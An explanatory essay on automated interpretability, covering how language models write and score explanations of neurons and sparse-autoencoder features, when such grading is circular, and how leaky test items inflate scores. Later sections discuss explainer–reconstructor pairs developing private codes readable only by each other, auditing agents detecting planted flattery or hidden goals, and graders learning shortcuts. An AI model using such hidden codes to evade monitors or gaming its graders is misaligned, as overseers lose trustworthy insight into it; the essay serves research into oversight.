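# Circularity when language models both write and grade explanations of other models

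## How do language models write and grade explanations of other models?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what goes on inside another. It is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. For years people wrote these descriptions by hand, but since 2023 language models have taken over much of that work. Language models also grade the descriptions, and researchers use the scores to decide whether to trust a description. Often the same model does both jobs. The worry about circularity is that a misreading shared by the writer and the grader could receive a high score. How serious this is depends on what the grader is given and what is done with its answer.

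### Neurons, activations and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one intermediate dimension, or position, in a layer's feed-forward network, the part that transforms each token's numbers separately. The value a neuron takes on a given token is its activation, and a neuron with a positive activation has "fired". Researchers can record a neuron's activation on every token of a text without interpreting what the neuron is for.

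Single neurons turned out to be hard to describe because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons.

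A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that searches for those directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, it takes a list of activations **x** from one layer and computes

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c}$$

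where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and **x̂** is an attempt to rebuild the original list. Training adjusts *M* and **b** to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in **c**, so that most entries are zero for any one token. Each row of *M* is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and the matching entry of **c** is the feature's activation. A feature can take the place of a neuron because it also has an activation for every token, and it likewise needs an explanation of what it responds to.

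Autoencoders can produce far more features than one person could label. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Within a year, the company had trained an autoencoder with 34 million features, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026). At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 283 years to label that set. Careful labelling takes longer than a minute, because the labeller has to read dozens of passages, guess what they have in common and test the guess on new passages. When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared human and machine explanations in 2024, the models covered 350 features and the one human covered 35.

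### The method of 2023

OpenAI's response to the labelling problem set the pattern for nearly all later work. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 both to label neurons and to score the labels. The neurons came from GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. Each neuron went through three steps.

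The first task was to explain each neuron. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, picked the five excerpts containing its highest activations. They set negative activations to zero and rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They then gave GPT-4 these excerpts, with one token and its number on each line, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

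In the next step, simulation, GPT-4 started afresh with the description and some new excerpts, but no activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token. A grader that works this way is called a simulator.

The last step needed no language model at all. A program compared the predictions with the activations that GPT-2 XL had really produced on those excerpts, and took the correlation between the two as the score. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token *t*, $\hat{a}_t$ for the predicted one and bars for averages, the formula in OpenAI's code, which Chen (2026) sets out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, is

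$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The sums run over all tokens of all test excerpts together. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values. A score near 0 means the two have little or no linear relation, and a negative score means the predictions tend to fall when the real values rise. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because it measures only the pattern of the predictions and not their size.

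In one common setting, the test used five excerpts on which the neuron fired strongly and five drawn at random. The strong excerpts were included because most neurons fire so rarely that a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict, but they also bias the test towards the neuron's strongest activations.

To see how the arithmetic works, suppose a feature fires strongly on the word "stop" when it follows a negation, and only faintly on "stop" elsewhere. The test text is "You don't stop at every stop", and each word is one token. One explanation is "the word 'stop'". A more specific one is "'stop' after a negation".

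| | You | don't | stop | at | every | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after a negation" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, so their distances from the average are −2, −1, 7, −2, −2 and 0. The first row of predictions averages 3, with distances −3, −3, 6, −3, −3 and 6. Multiplying each real distance by the matching predicted one and adding the products gives 63. The squared distances add up to 62 for the real activations and 108 for the predictions, so the score is 63 / √(62 × 108), or about 0.77. The careful explanation scores 63 / √(62 × 67.5), or about 0.97.

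The better explanation does score higher under the formula, but 0.77 is a high score for a description that omits the condition on which the feature depends. The score could be even higher in ordinary text, where a second "stop" would seldom appear and reveal the mistake. The example is based on a real "don't stop" neuron. The contributions note to the OpenAI paper credits Leo Gao with discovering it and with being the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

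The 2023 method mostly failed by its own scores. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147 and that scores fell steeply for larger subject models. A low score is ambiguous, because the explanation may be wrong, the simulator may be too weak to apply a correct one, or the neuron may have no short description to find.

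High scores are also ambiguous, and this ambiguity matters more for circularity. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the simulator is an opaque language model, so a high correlation may reflect either a good description or just the simulator's skill at guessing patterns. The OpenAI team had recognized a version of this problem, that an explanation might work as a kind of code that helps GPT-4 make predictions but means nothing to a person. They asked people to compare explanations and found that people preferred the ones with higher scores.

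They also had a stricter test called ablation scoring, which overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the subject model runs and measures how much the model's output changes. The score is 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if the predictions do no better than using the neuron's average value everywhere. The test took a lot of compute, and the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found a reasonable stand-in.

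Researchers soon extended the procedure from neurons to features. Cunningham and colleagues printed GPT-4's explanations for the first five features of one autoencoder. The features were stored in arbitrary order, so the list is a fair sample of what the method produced at the time. The explanation "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one describing the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than making no prediction at all.

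### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the grading model must predict the feature's activation on every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI proposed two tests that need less compute, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Both test how well a reader can use an explanation to separate text that activates the feature from text that does not.

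In detection, the grader receives the explanation and a set of short texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. For example, a stricter version of the "stop" feature might stay at zero unless a negation comes before the word. The correct answer would then be yes for "You don't stop at every stop" and no for "The bus stop was empty", and a grader that relied on the broad explanation would get the second text wrong. Fuzzing tests single tokens. Each text has some tokens marked, and the grader judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In "You don't stop at every stop", the correct answer is yes if the first "stop" is marked and no if "every" is marked. An explanation that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues advise running both.

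Papers usually report the result as balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the grader says yes when yes is right and how often it says no when no is right. A grader that always says yes or guesses at random gets 0.5. Like simulation, both tests compare the grader's answers with recorded activations, so their graders are still simulators, but with coarser predictions.

Detection and fuzzing cost much less than simulation. For 100,000 features, with the open model Llama 70B as grader and 100 texts per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate a cost of $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation and $18,700 for the form that predicts token by token. Detection and fuzzing also seem to agree with human ratings about as well as simulation does. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on a four-point scale, and the rank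 correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Detection and fuzzing are now the standard scores. Chen notes that researchers use them to compare different autoencoders and different explainers, and examines a thousand fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Some of Neuronpedia's test items have flaws that let a grader answer without the explanation. SAEBench, a widely used benchmark for autoencoders, uses a form of detection with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Some papers still use simulation. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines its score as the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out text, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) computes simulation scores with Gemini Flash.

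Some researchers still use one model to both write and grade explanations, as they did in 2023. EleutherAI used Llama 3 70B as explainer and scorer in most of its experiments. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro both to write explanations and to judge them. Other researchers split the roles. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model, which come from different developers, each write descriptions and test the other's.

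### From one feature to a whole model

Predicting activations does not answer every question about an explanation. Zhang and Wang observe that a feature with five unrelated triggers can score as well as a feature with one if the explanation lists all five. To check whether a label names a single clear idea, researchers use a judge, a grader that reads the explanation and returns a verdict. In 2024, Anthropic had Claude 3 write explanations for features and then rate their relevance as high, partial or nil. The rubric in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) is more detailed. Its judge receives the explanation and passages marked to show where the feature fired, and gives 5 for a precise and nearly complete account and 3 for one that is useful but moderately broad. It is told to be strict with labels such as "things" or "important words". Although such a judge sees the activations marked in the text, no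 program then compares its verdict with them, which is a real loss compared with simulation.

The explainer's job has also grown. In the 2023 method, it received five excerpts and answered once. MAIA, a 2024 system that Atkinson and Feucht describe, had GPT-4V run experiments on image models. It could generate a picture, edit it, measure how strongly a neuron responded, and plan the next trial. An auditing agent extends this from a neuron to an entire model. It is a language model with tools that questions the subject model, may inspect its features, and reports what it finds, for instance that the model flatters people who show it their poems. OpenAI was already considering this direction in 2023, when it wrote that it wanted models to form and test general hypotheses as a human researcher would, and that it eventually wanted to check its largest models for safety problems. The correlation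 formula can't score a report about flattery, though, because no row of activations corresponds to such a claim, so a judge has to decide whether the report is right. The judge can have an answer key if researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into the subject model (a planted behaviour), but evaluating agents is difficult even then.

The table sets out who receives what in each arrangement.

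| Role | What it sees | Where a real measurement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Ordinary text or questions | Its activations and outputs are the measurements |
| Explainer of one neuron or feature | Texts on which the unit fires, with activations or marked tokens | In the prompt, as the data to summarise |
| Auditing agent (explainer of a whole model) | The subject model's answers, and the results of any tools it runs | In the results of the tests it chooses to make |
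| Simulator (grader) | The explanation and new texts, without activations; in fuzzing, also marked tokens | After it answers, when a program compares its predictions with recorded activations |
| Judge of a feature label (grader) | The explanation, usually with texts in which the firing tokens are marked | In the prompt only |
| Judge of an audit report (grader) | The report, and an answer key if researchers planted the behaviour | Through the answer key, or through any transcripts and tool results it receives |

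## When is the grading circular, and when is it not?

The argument that such grading is circular assumes that a score is evidence for an explanation only if the grader could have found the explanation wrong, and that a model similar to the explainer tends to fail where the explainer fails. If both assumptions are true, a similar model would often approve the explanation even if it were false, so its approval is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

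*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how an explanation can be found wrong. A model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers no, the explanation was wrong about the model, however sensible it sounded. But requiring only that a grader could have found an explanation wrong is too weak, because a grader that catches one false explanation in a thousand meets that requirement. The more often a grader passes true explanations relative to false ones, the stronger the evidence a pass provides. If it passes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, a pass triples the odds that an explanation is true, but if it passes 90% of both, a pass leaves those odds unchanged.

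The second premise is an empirical claim about particular pairs of models, and similarity can help as well as hurt. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a separate model reads an explanation and predicts how the explained model will answer a related question, and the prediction is checked against the real answer. Models' explanations of themselves led to better predictions than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a similar advantage for models trained to explain their own internals. Both results concern explainers that resemble the model they explain, so they don't show how well a grader that resembles the explainer will do. They do count against the simple remedy of using an unrelated model for every job, since an unrelated model may write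 worse explanations.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also requires that nothing except the grader's opinion could expose the error. That depends on what happens to the grader's answer.

### What the grader's answer is compared with

The score depends only on how closely the simulator's predictions match the recorded activations, not on whether the simulator would rate the explanation as good. If GPT-4 writes a wrong explanation of a neuron and then accepts it when simulating, its predictions will be wrong and the score will fall, provided that the test texts include cases where the explanation and the neuron's behavior differ.

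Some early reactions to the 2023 method missed this. In the forum thread *New OpenAI Paper*, one commenter objected that making "a model understand a model" did not look safe, and others argued over whether any system can understand itself. Another commenter had already mentioned that interpretations could be tested empirically by comparing simulated activations with actual ones, which is the better answer to the charge of circularity.

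Huang, Geiger and colleagues raised a more damaging objection in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (September 2023). They read each explanation as a claim that a neuron fires on all texts that refer to a concept, and on no others. Among the 0.6% of neurons with the best explanations, neurons fired on only 64% of the texts where the explanations implied they would (a precision of 0.64). Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons to test whether these carried the named concept towards the model's output, and found little or no effect.

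GPT-4 did not judge the explanations of these neurons, though the wording of two papers suggests that it approved its own work. Huang and colleagues describe the neurons as well explained by "GPT-4's own assessment", and Bills and colleagues wrote that the explanations worked "according to GPT-4". The more likely problem is the choice of test texts. An explanation can predict a neuron's activity well on the excerpts that activate it most strongly and on a few random ones, but still fail on texts written to probe the named concept.

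The activation check also tests only when a neuron is active, not what it does. Bills and colleagues gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. Both explanations predict the same activations, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

There is a further gap, which is that a claim can be false without spoiling the prediction. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make it easy to see. One copy of the subject model receives the whole list of activations at a single token and describes it in a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the list. The reconstructor is therefore a simulator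 that predicts thousands of numbers at once. With $h$ for the real list, $\hat{h}$ for the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ for the average list, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Training pushes both copies towards a higher score, and Anthropic's pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the description to be readable or even related to what the activations encode.

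Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a two-part description of a model's state. The first part names the apologetic words that triggered the state, such as "sorry", and the second interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Replacing the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as far as the new words change the reconstruction.

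Experiments support them. For *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a team in the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme trained one pair starting from Claude's honest guesses about what a model would be thinking, and another starting from statements that Claude was told to make false. After training, the pairs scored 0.70 and 0.68 respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the explanations' claims against the source text and judged 7.6% of the first pair's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. The team suspects that a few true details account for most of the score, since even the false explanations usually quoted the last word of the text correctly.

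*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more direct test on 40 conversations. The right description always beat descriptions of other activations, but it beat fluent descriptions with one, two or four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The check against real activations shows which activation a description belongs to, but gives only weak evidence that any one sentence in it is true.

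An answer key gives the judge a different kind of outside check. If researchers trained a subject model to flatter poets, that fact does not depend on any language model's judgment, and an agent that reports that the model is fond of chess is wrong even if every judge rates the report highly. A key can also catch errors that the activation check misses. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests of whether descriptions reveal, for example, that a hint had misled the model or that it had made something up without saying so. Results on every test improved early in training, but longer training made some of them worse.

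The judge can use the key to check only the findings it covers. If a report names the planted flattery and adds four other findings, those four go unchecked. The judge must also decide whether "tends to be encouraging about creative work" counts as a match, and a lenient judge will say yes. Sometimes the key itself is doubtful. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses existing interpretability techniques as ground truth, and where such a technique relies on model-written labels, a model's mistake can become the official answer. The largest limit is that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to models in which nobody planted anything. Šekrst and Geld stress that a production model has no such known answer for hidden goals or strategic deception, the things auditors most want to find.

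A judge without an answer key receives the report and whatever evidence the explainer attached. The transcripts may be genuine, but the explainer chose them, and even an honest selection can support a false conclusion. Because nothing outside the language models informs the verdict, the circularity argument applies in full. The verdict's value depends on how much the judge's errors differ from the explainer's.

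Researchers can sometimes add a partial check by changing the conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when it does not say so. They acknowledge that nobody can observe this belief. A language model graded whether each description mentioned a test, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. That agreement shows that the grader read the descriptions correctly, but not that they were true of the model. The researchers also made prompts more realistic and compared tests with ordinary use, and the measure changed as they had predicted. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. That seems right, but the experiment could have failed, unlike a judge's approval of a report based on the report's own evidence.

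Using a source to show that the same source is reliable is called epistemic circularity. William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) discusses the case of sight. If you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the window and I check by looking, my check relies on sight too. This differs from the logical circle of "p, therefore p", because the conclusion is not among the premises. Alston argues that a record of such checks can even justify trust in sight, if sight is in fact reliable, but that it cannot persuade anyone who seriously doubts it. He later conceded, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, that crystal-ball gazers could offer the same defence. Testing a source with itself can still reveal inconsistency. The encyclopedia notes, following Alvin Goldman, that randomly unreliable vision would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs,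 whereas vision that erred systematically could go on looking reliable. Similarly, a language model that contradicts itself when it grades its own explanations has shown a fault, but one that never does may only be consistently wrong. Alston thought that we cannot avoid the circularity with perception, because every good argument for its reliability draws on perception. We are in a better position with language models, because a program can record activations without relying on a language model's judgement.

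### Three failures that are easy to confuse

A shared blind spot is an error in a particular explanation that the explainer makes and the grader misses for the same reason. Inflated agreement occurs across a whole set of verdicts when the models agree more often than their accuracy justifies, because their errors are correlated. A grader is exploitable if the score it gives can go up without the explanation becoming truer. This is a fault in the grader alone, whoever wrote the explanation.

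A shared blind spot need not inflate overall agreement. Suppose an explainer gets 10 labels in 100 wrong and a judge misjudges 10 of the 100. If their errors were independent, they would coincide on about one label. Now suppose they coincide on exactly one, because both models overlook negations. The models share a blind spot, but their total agreement is no higher than chance predicts. The explainer also can't exploit the blind spot by leaving the negation out, because a judge that overlooks negations gives the same mark to "the word 'stop'" and "'stop' after a negation".

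Inflated agreement can occur on its own. Suppose two judges from one model family both misread a passage in a rare dialect and reject every label for the feature, including the correct one. A researcher who uses the second judge to confirm the first will be too confident, even though the explainer made no error for them to miss and no rewording would raise the mark. Asking the same judge again would not help. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use measurement theory to distinguish random errors, which make repeated measurements disagree, from systematic errors, which make a measurement invalid even if it comes out the same every time.

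A grader can be exploitable even if it comes from a different developer and shares none of the explainer's mistakes. For example, it may give higher marks to longer labels, so that a few empty words raise the score. Human graders can have the same weakness. This does the most harm when someone uses the marks to select explanations or train the explainer, because both then favour padding.

### Some hard cases

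When the same model is both explainer and simulator, as in the 2023 method, its predictions are still checked against real activations, so the grading is less circular than it looks. Using a simulator from another developer would not remove the limits of the test texts. If the model acts as a judge instead of a simulator, its grades have no such check. Knowing that the same model did both jobs is therefore of little use to readers unless they also know whether the second job was simulating or judging.

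Judges from different developers may not be independent if they all see the same evidence. Suppose an auditing agent reports that the subject model flatters poets, and attaches six conversations in which the model praised a poem. All six poems happened to be good. Judges from three developers read the conversations and agree that the report is well supported. A conversation in which the model criticises a bad poem would refute the report, but none of the judges has one. Adding a judge from a fourth developer would not fix this, because that judge would read the same six conversations, but letting a judge run its own conversations might.

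The hardest case is a private code, a phrase that two models read alike and a person reads differently. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, produced such phrases in a small artificial setting, where stories and marketplace scenes came from fixed templates and the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the explainer and its reconstructor settled on false wording that the reconstruction depended on. In one scenario, the wording filled a slot whose value the subject model had not yet read, so it could not have been describing the activation. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the explainer's output. For the slots that carried private codes, the share of claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their influence, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

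The wording is false only as English and successfully passes information between the two models, so the problem is an exploitable grader rather than a shared blind spot, and this grader passes a test against real activations. Anthropic looked for similar codes in its own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, any of which should disrupt a code that depends on exact wording. Scores dropped only slightly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden messages. This result is less reassuring about whether the descriptions are true. Dingeto found that the score of a publicly released pair also held up under paraphrase, and that its reconstructions depended on only about 2% of the specific claims in the text. The method undercounts, so 2% is a lower bound, but most of that score seems to come from the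 general gist.

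## Can an explanation score well without being used?

Comparing a grader's predictions with real activations shows whether the predictions were right, but not whether the explanation made them right. The test items may have revealed the answer, or the grader may have known enough to guess it. In either case, a false explanation would have scored about as well as a true one. Dingeto found an extreme case of this problem, in which a score depended on only about 2% of the claims in a description.

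To check whether the grader used the explanations, researchers can calculate a baseline, the score anyone could reach on the same items without reading the explanation. They can also shuffle the explanations, so that the grader works on each feature with an explanation written for a different one. If shuffling barely changes the score, the grader was not relying on the explanations.

### Marks that give the answer away

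Chen studied Neuronpedia's fuzzing of 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The study looked at how Neuronpedia had prepared the marked texts and at the verdicts it had stored from 1,001 grading runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B were the graders in all but one run. A typical run has 20 texts on which the feature fires and five on which it does not.

To prepare a firing text, a program finds the token with the highest activation and cuts out that token and the eight on either side. The peak should therefore be the ninth of the 17 tokens, and it was in 91.3% of cases. The program then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak, and the marked tokens nearly always include the ninth.

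A text on which the feature does not fire has no activations to guide the marks, so the program picks positions at random. But it restarts its random number generator from the same value each time, so the marks land in the same places in text after text. Those places almost never include the ninth token. Anyone who knows this can answer yes if the ninth token is marked and no otherwise, without reading the explanation or the text.

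That rule reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which had the explanations in front of them, averaged 0.838.

The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen reconstructed from the program's code, because Neuronpedia kept the texts, activations and verdicts but not the marks. The stored activations determine the marks in firing texts and the number of marks in the other texts. The positions of the marks in those other texts are less certain because they depend on which version of the code Neuronpedia ran, which Chen had to infer.

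A more cautious assumption is that the positions really were random. The non-firing texts carry 3.6 marks on average, so the ninth of 17 tokens would be marked by chance about a fifth of the time, and the rule would then give a false positive. This lowers its balanced accuracy to 0.880, which is still above the graders' average, but the rule beats them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a margin that chance could explain.

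A rule that only counts the marked tokens, ignoring where they are, scores 0.969, almost as well as looking at the ninth token. In the runs that Chen examined, non-activating texts had nearly twice as many marks as activating ones (3.6 compared with 1.9), although according to Neuronpedia's description of the test, non-activating texts have random tokens marked in the same proportion as activating ones. The program decides how many tokens to mark in non-activating texts by counting every active token in the activating texts, but in the activating texts it marks only the tokens above the 30% threshold.

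Other versions of the test have different flaws. Neuronpedia's newer runs, on the model Gemma 2, use 127-token windows in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the centre-token rule scores 0.552, close to guessing. Counting marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the graders, though Chen found only 27 such runs. Delphi, EleutherAI's current software for these tests, marks the 25th token in every non-firing text but in only 4.3% of firing texts, so answering yes whenever that token is unmarked scores 0.978. Delphi also takes ten of each feature's 50 test texts from the set the explainer has already seen. SAEBench centres its windows too, but it uses detection, in which the grader sees no marks, so these rules don't apply to it.

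Chen also derives the most that any rule of this kind can score. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of marks in firing texts and $P_-$ the distribution in the others. For any rule *g* that looks only at the marks,

$$\mathrm{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\bigr)$$

where BA is balanced accuracy and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose 60% of firing texts have two marks and the rest have three, while only 10% of non-firing texts have two and the rest have three. The largest gap is 0.5, so no rule can score above 0.75. Answering yes to texts with two marks reaches that limit, because it is right on 60% of the firing texts and 90% of the others.

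If the distributions are identical, the limit is 0.5 and the marks are useless as a clue. A simple repair would therefore be to copy the marks for each non-firing text from a randomly chosen firing text of the same length. Chen proved that this would work but did not build such a test.

### The scores of 2023

The simulation scores that Bills and colleagues published have a related weakness. The released files list each neuron's five strongest test excerpts before the random ones. For 400 of the neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for every token after that. This rule, which ignores the explanations, had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data, which gives it a slight advantage. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the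 excerpts, so it could not have used the same rule.

What the comparison does reveal is how high a score can go without any information about which words matter. The correlation *r* splits exactly into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\;r_w + \eta\hat{\eta}\,r_b$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. The share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts is $\eta^2$, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each excerpt's true average for every word in it would score exactly $\eta$. On these neurons $\eta$ averages 0.288, far above GPT-4's score.

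Splitting the score also shows where an improvement comes from. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197 with the same explanations and excerpts, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from the second term, so Jev was mostly better at telling active excerpts from quiet ones and only slightly better at finding the word that set the neuron off. A good explanation can legitimately help with both. But for an explanation about particular words, such as "'stop' after a negation", the first term is the more relevant test, and it can't be read from the total alone.

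### Did the graders take the shortcut?

Neuronpedia's graders are in much the same position as a student who gets 84% on a multiple-choice exam where the right answer is C 98% of the time. The student probably didn't notice the pattern, since ticking C every time would have earned 98%, and may well have known the subject. It is still a bad exam, because we can't tell from the mark alone how much the student knew.

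There is some direct evidence that the graders were not following the marks. For each of three graders, Chen found 16 texts, from a set of 50 features, where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. A grader that followed the rule would have got all 16 wrong. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 14 right, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 15. Sixteen texts is a very small sample, and finding them depended on the rebuilt marks. It is less clear whether the graders used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features where counting marks also does well, but this could be because features with sharp, clear activity are easier to score by either method.

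Chen then built a test without the position clue. It used 64-token windows of text from ordinary web pages. Some windows had the feature's peak at a random position, and others were chosen without regard to the feature. Jev's predictions for 49 features had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled. Always predicting activity at the same position scored at most 0.015, and predicting each window's true average would have scored only 0.166. Jev must therefore have been using the explanations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also used them, scoring 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

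Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features on Neuronpedia's cropped texts. That score is higher than 0.331 but is weaker evidence, because predicting activity only on the middle token scores about 0.72 on those texts. Some of the drop to 0.331 may be unrelated to cropping, since the new windows were also longer and more of them contained no activity.

Inflated scores would do less harm if the inflation left the order of features unchanged, because comparisons between features would still hold. Chen specified a test of this in advance. Jev's ranking of the 49 features on cropped texts correlated at 0.73 with its ranking on natural text and at 0.51 with the middle-token rule's ranking. The test therefore found no sign that cropping had spoiled the order, but it was not very sensitive. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it did not detect a problem until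 cropping made up 60% of the mixture.

A grader trained on such texts does learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model to predict where features fire, using explanations and cropped texts from Neuronpedia. It scored 0.526 on new features, while the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On natural text, the score of the model trained with explanations dropped to 0.193. There is little sign that general-purpose graders exploited the position of the marks or the peak, but a smaller grader trained on this material probably will.

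### When the grader can guess the answer

Even a test with no accidental clues can fail if the grader can guess the right response without the explanation. This is more likely when the grader has to predict a model's answers, because a capable language model can often work out a plausible answer by itself.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, tested whether explanations of a model's past answers help GPT-4 predict its future ones. It avoided questions with objectively correct answers because, if a model is good at calculus, a calculus lesson will help someone predict its answers while revealing nothing about the model. Its questions were yes-or-no dilemmas on 12 topics, including hiring decisions, harmful requests and flattery. Before each prediction, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions and the subject model's probability of answering yes to each, either with or without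 explanations.

The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With *y* for the real probability of a yes and $\tilde{y}$ for the predicted one, the error on a question is

$$y \log\frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

which is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the two move apart. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one subject model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations it was 0.09 to 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.10, depending on the kind of explanation. None of the four kinds reliably helped. They included the subject model's own step-by-step reasons and lists of the words that had most influenced it.

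To test whether GPT-4 had ignored the explanations, Mills and colleagues replaced the subject model with a simple formula and wrote true explanations of it by hand. A vague description of which parts of a question mattered reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights in the formula reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could use a helpful explanation, at least in this artificial case, so the earlier failure was probably due to the explanations themselves. Ten people who made predictions on a sample of the questions also gained no clear overall benefit from the original explanations.

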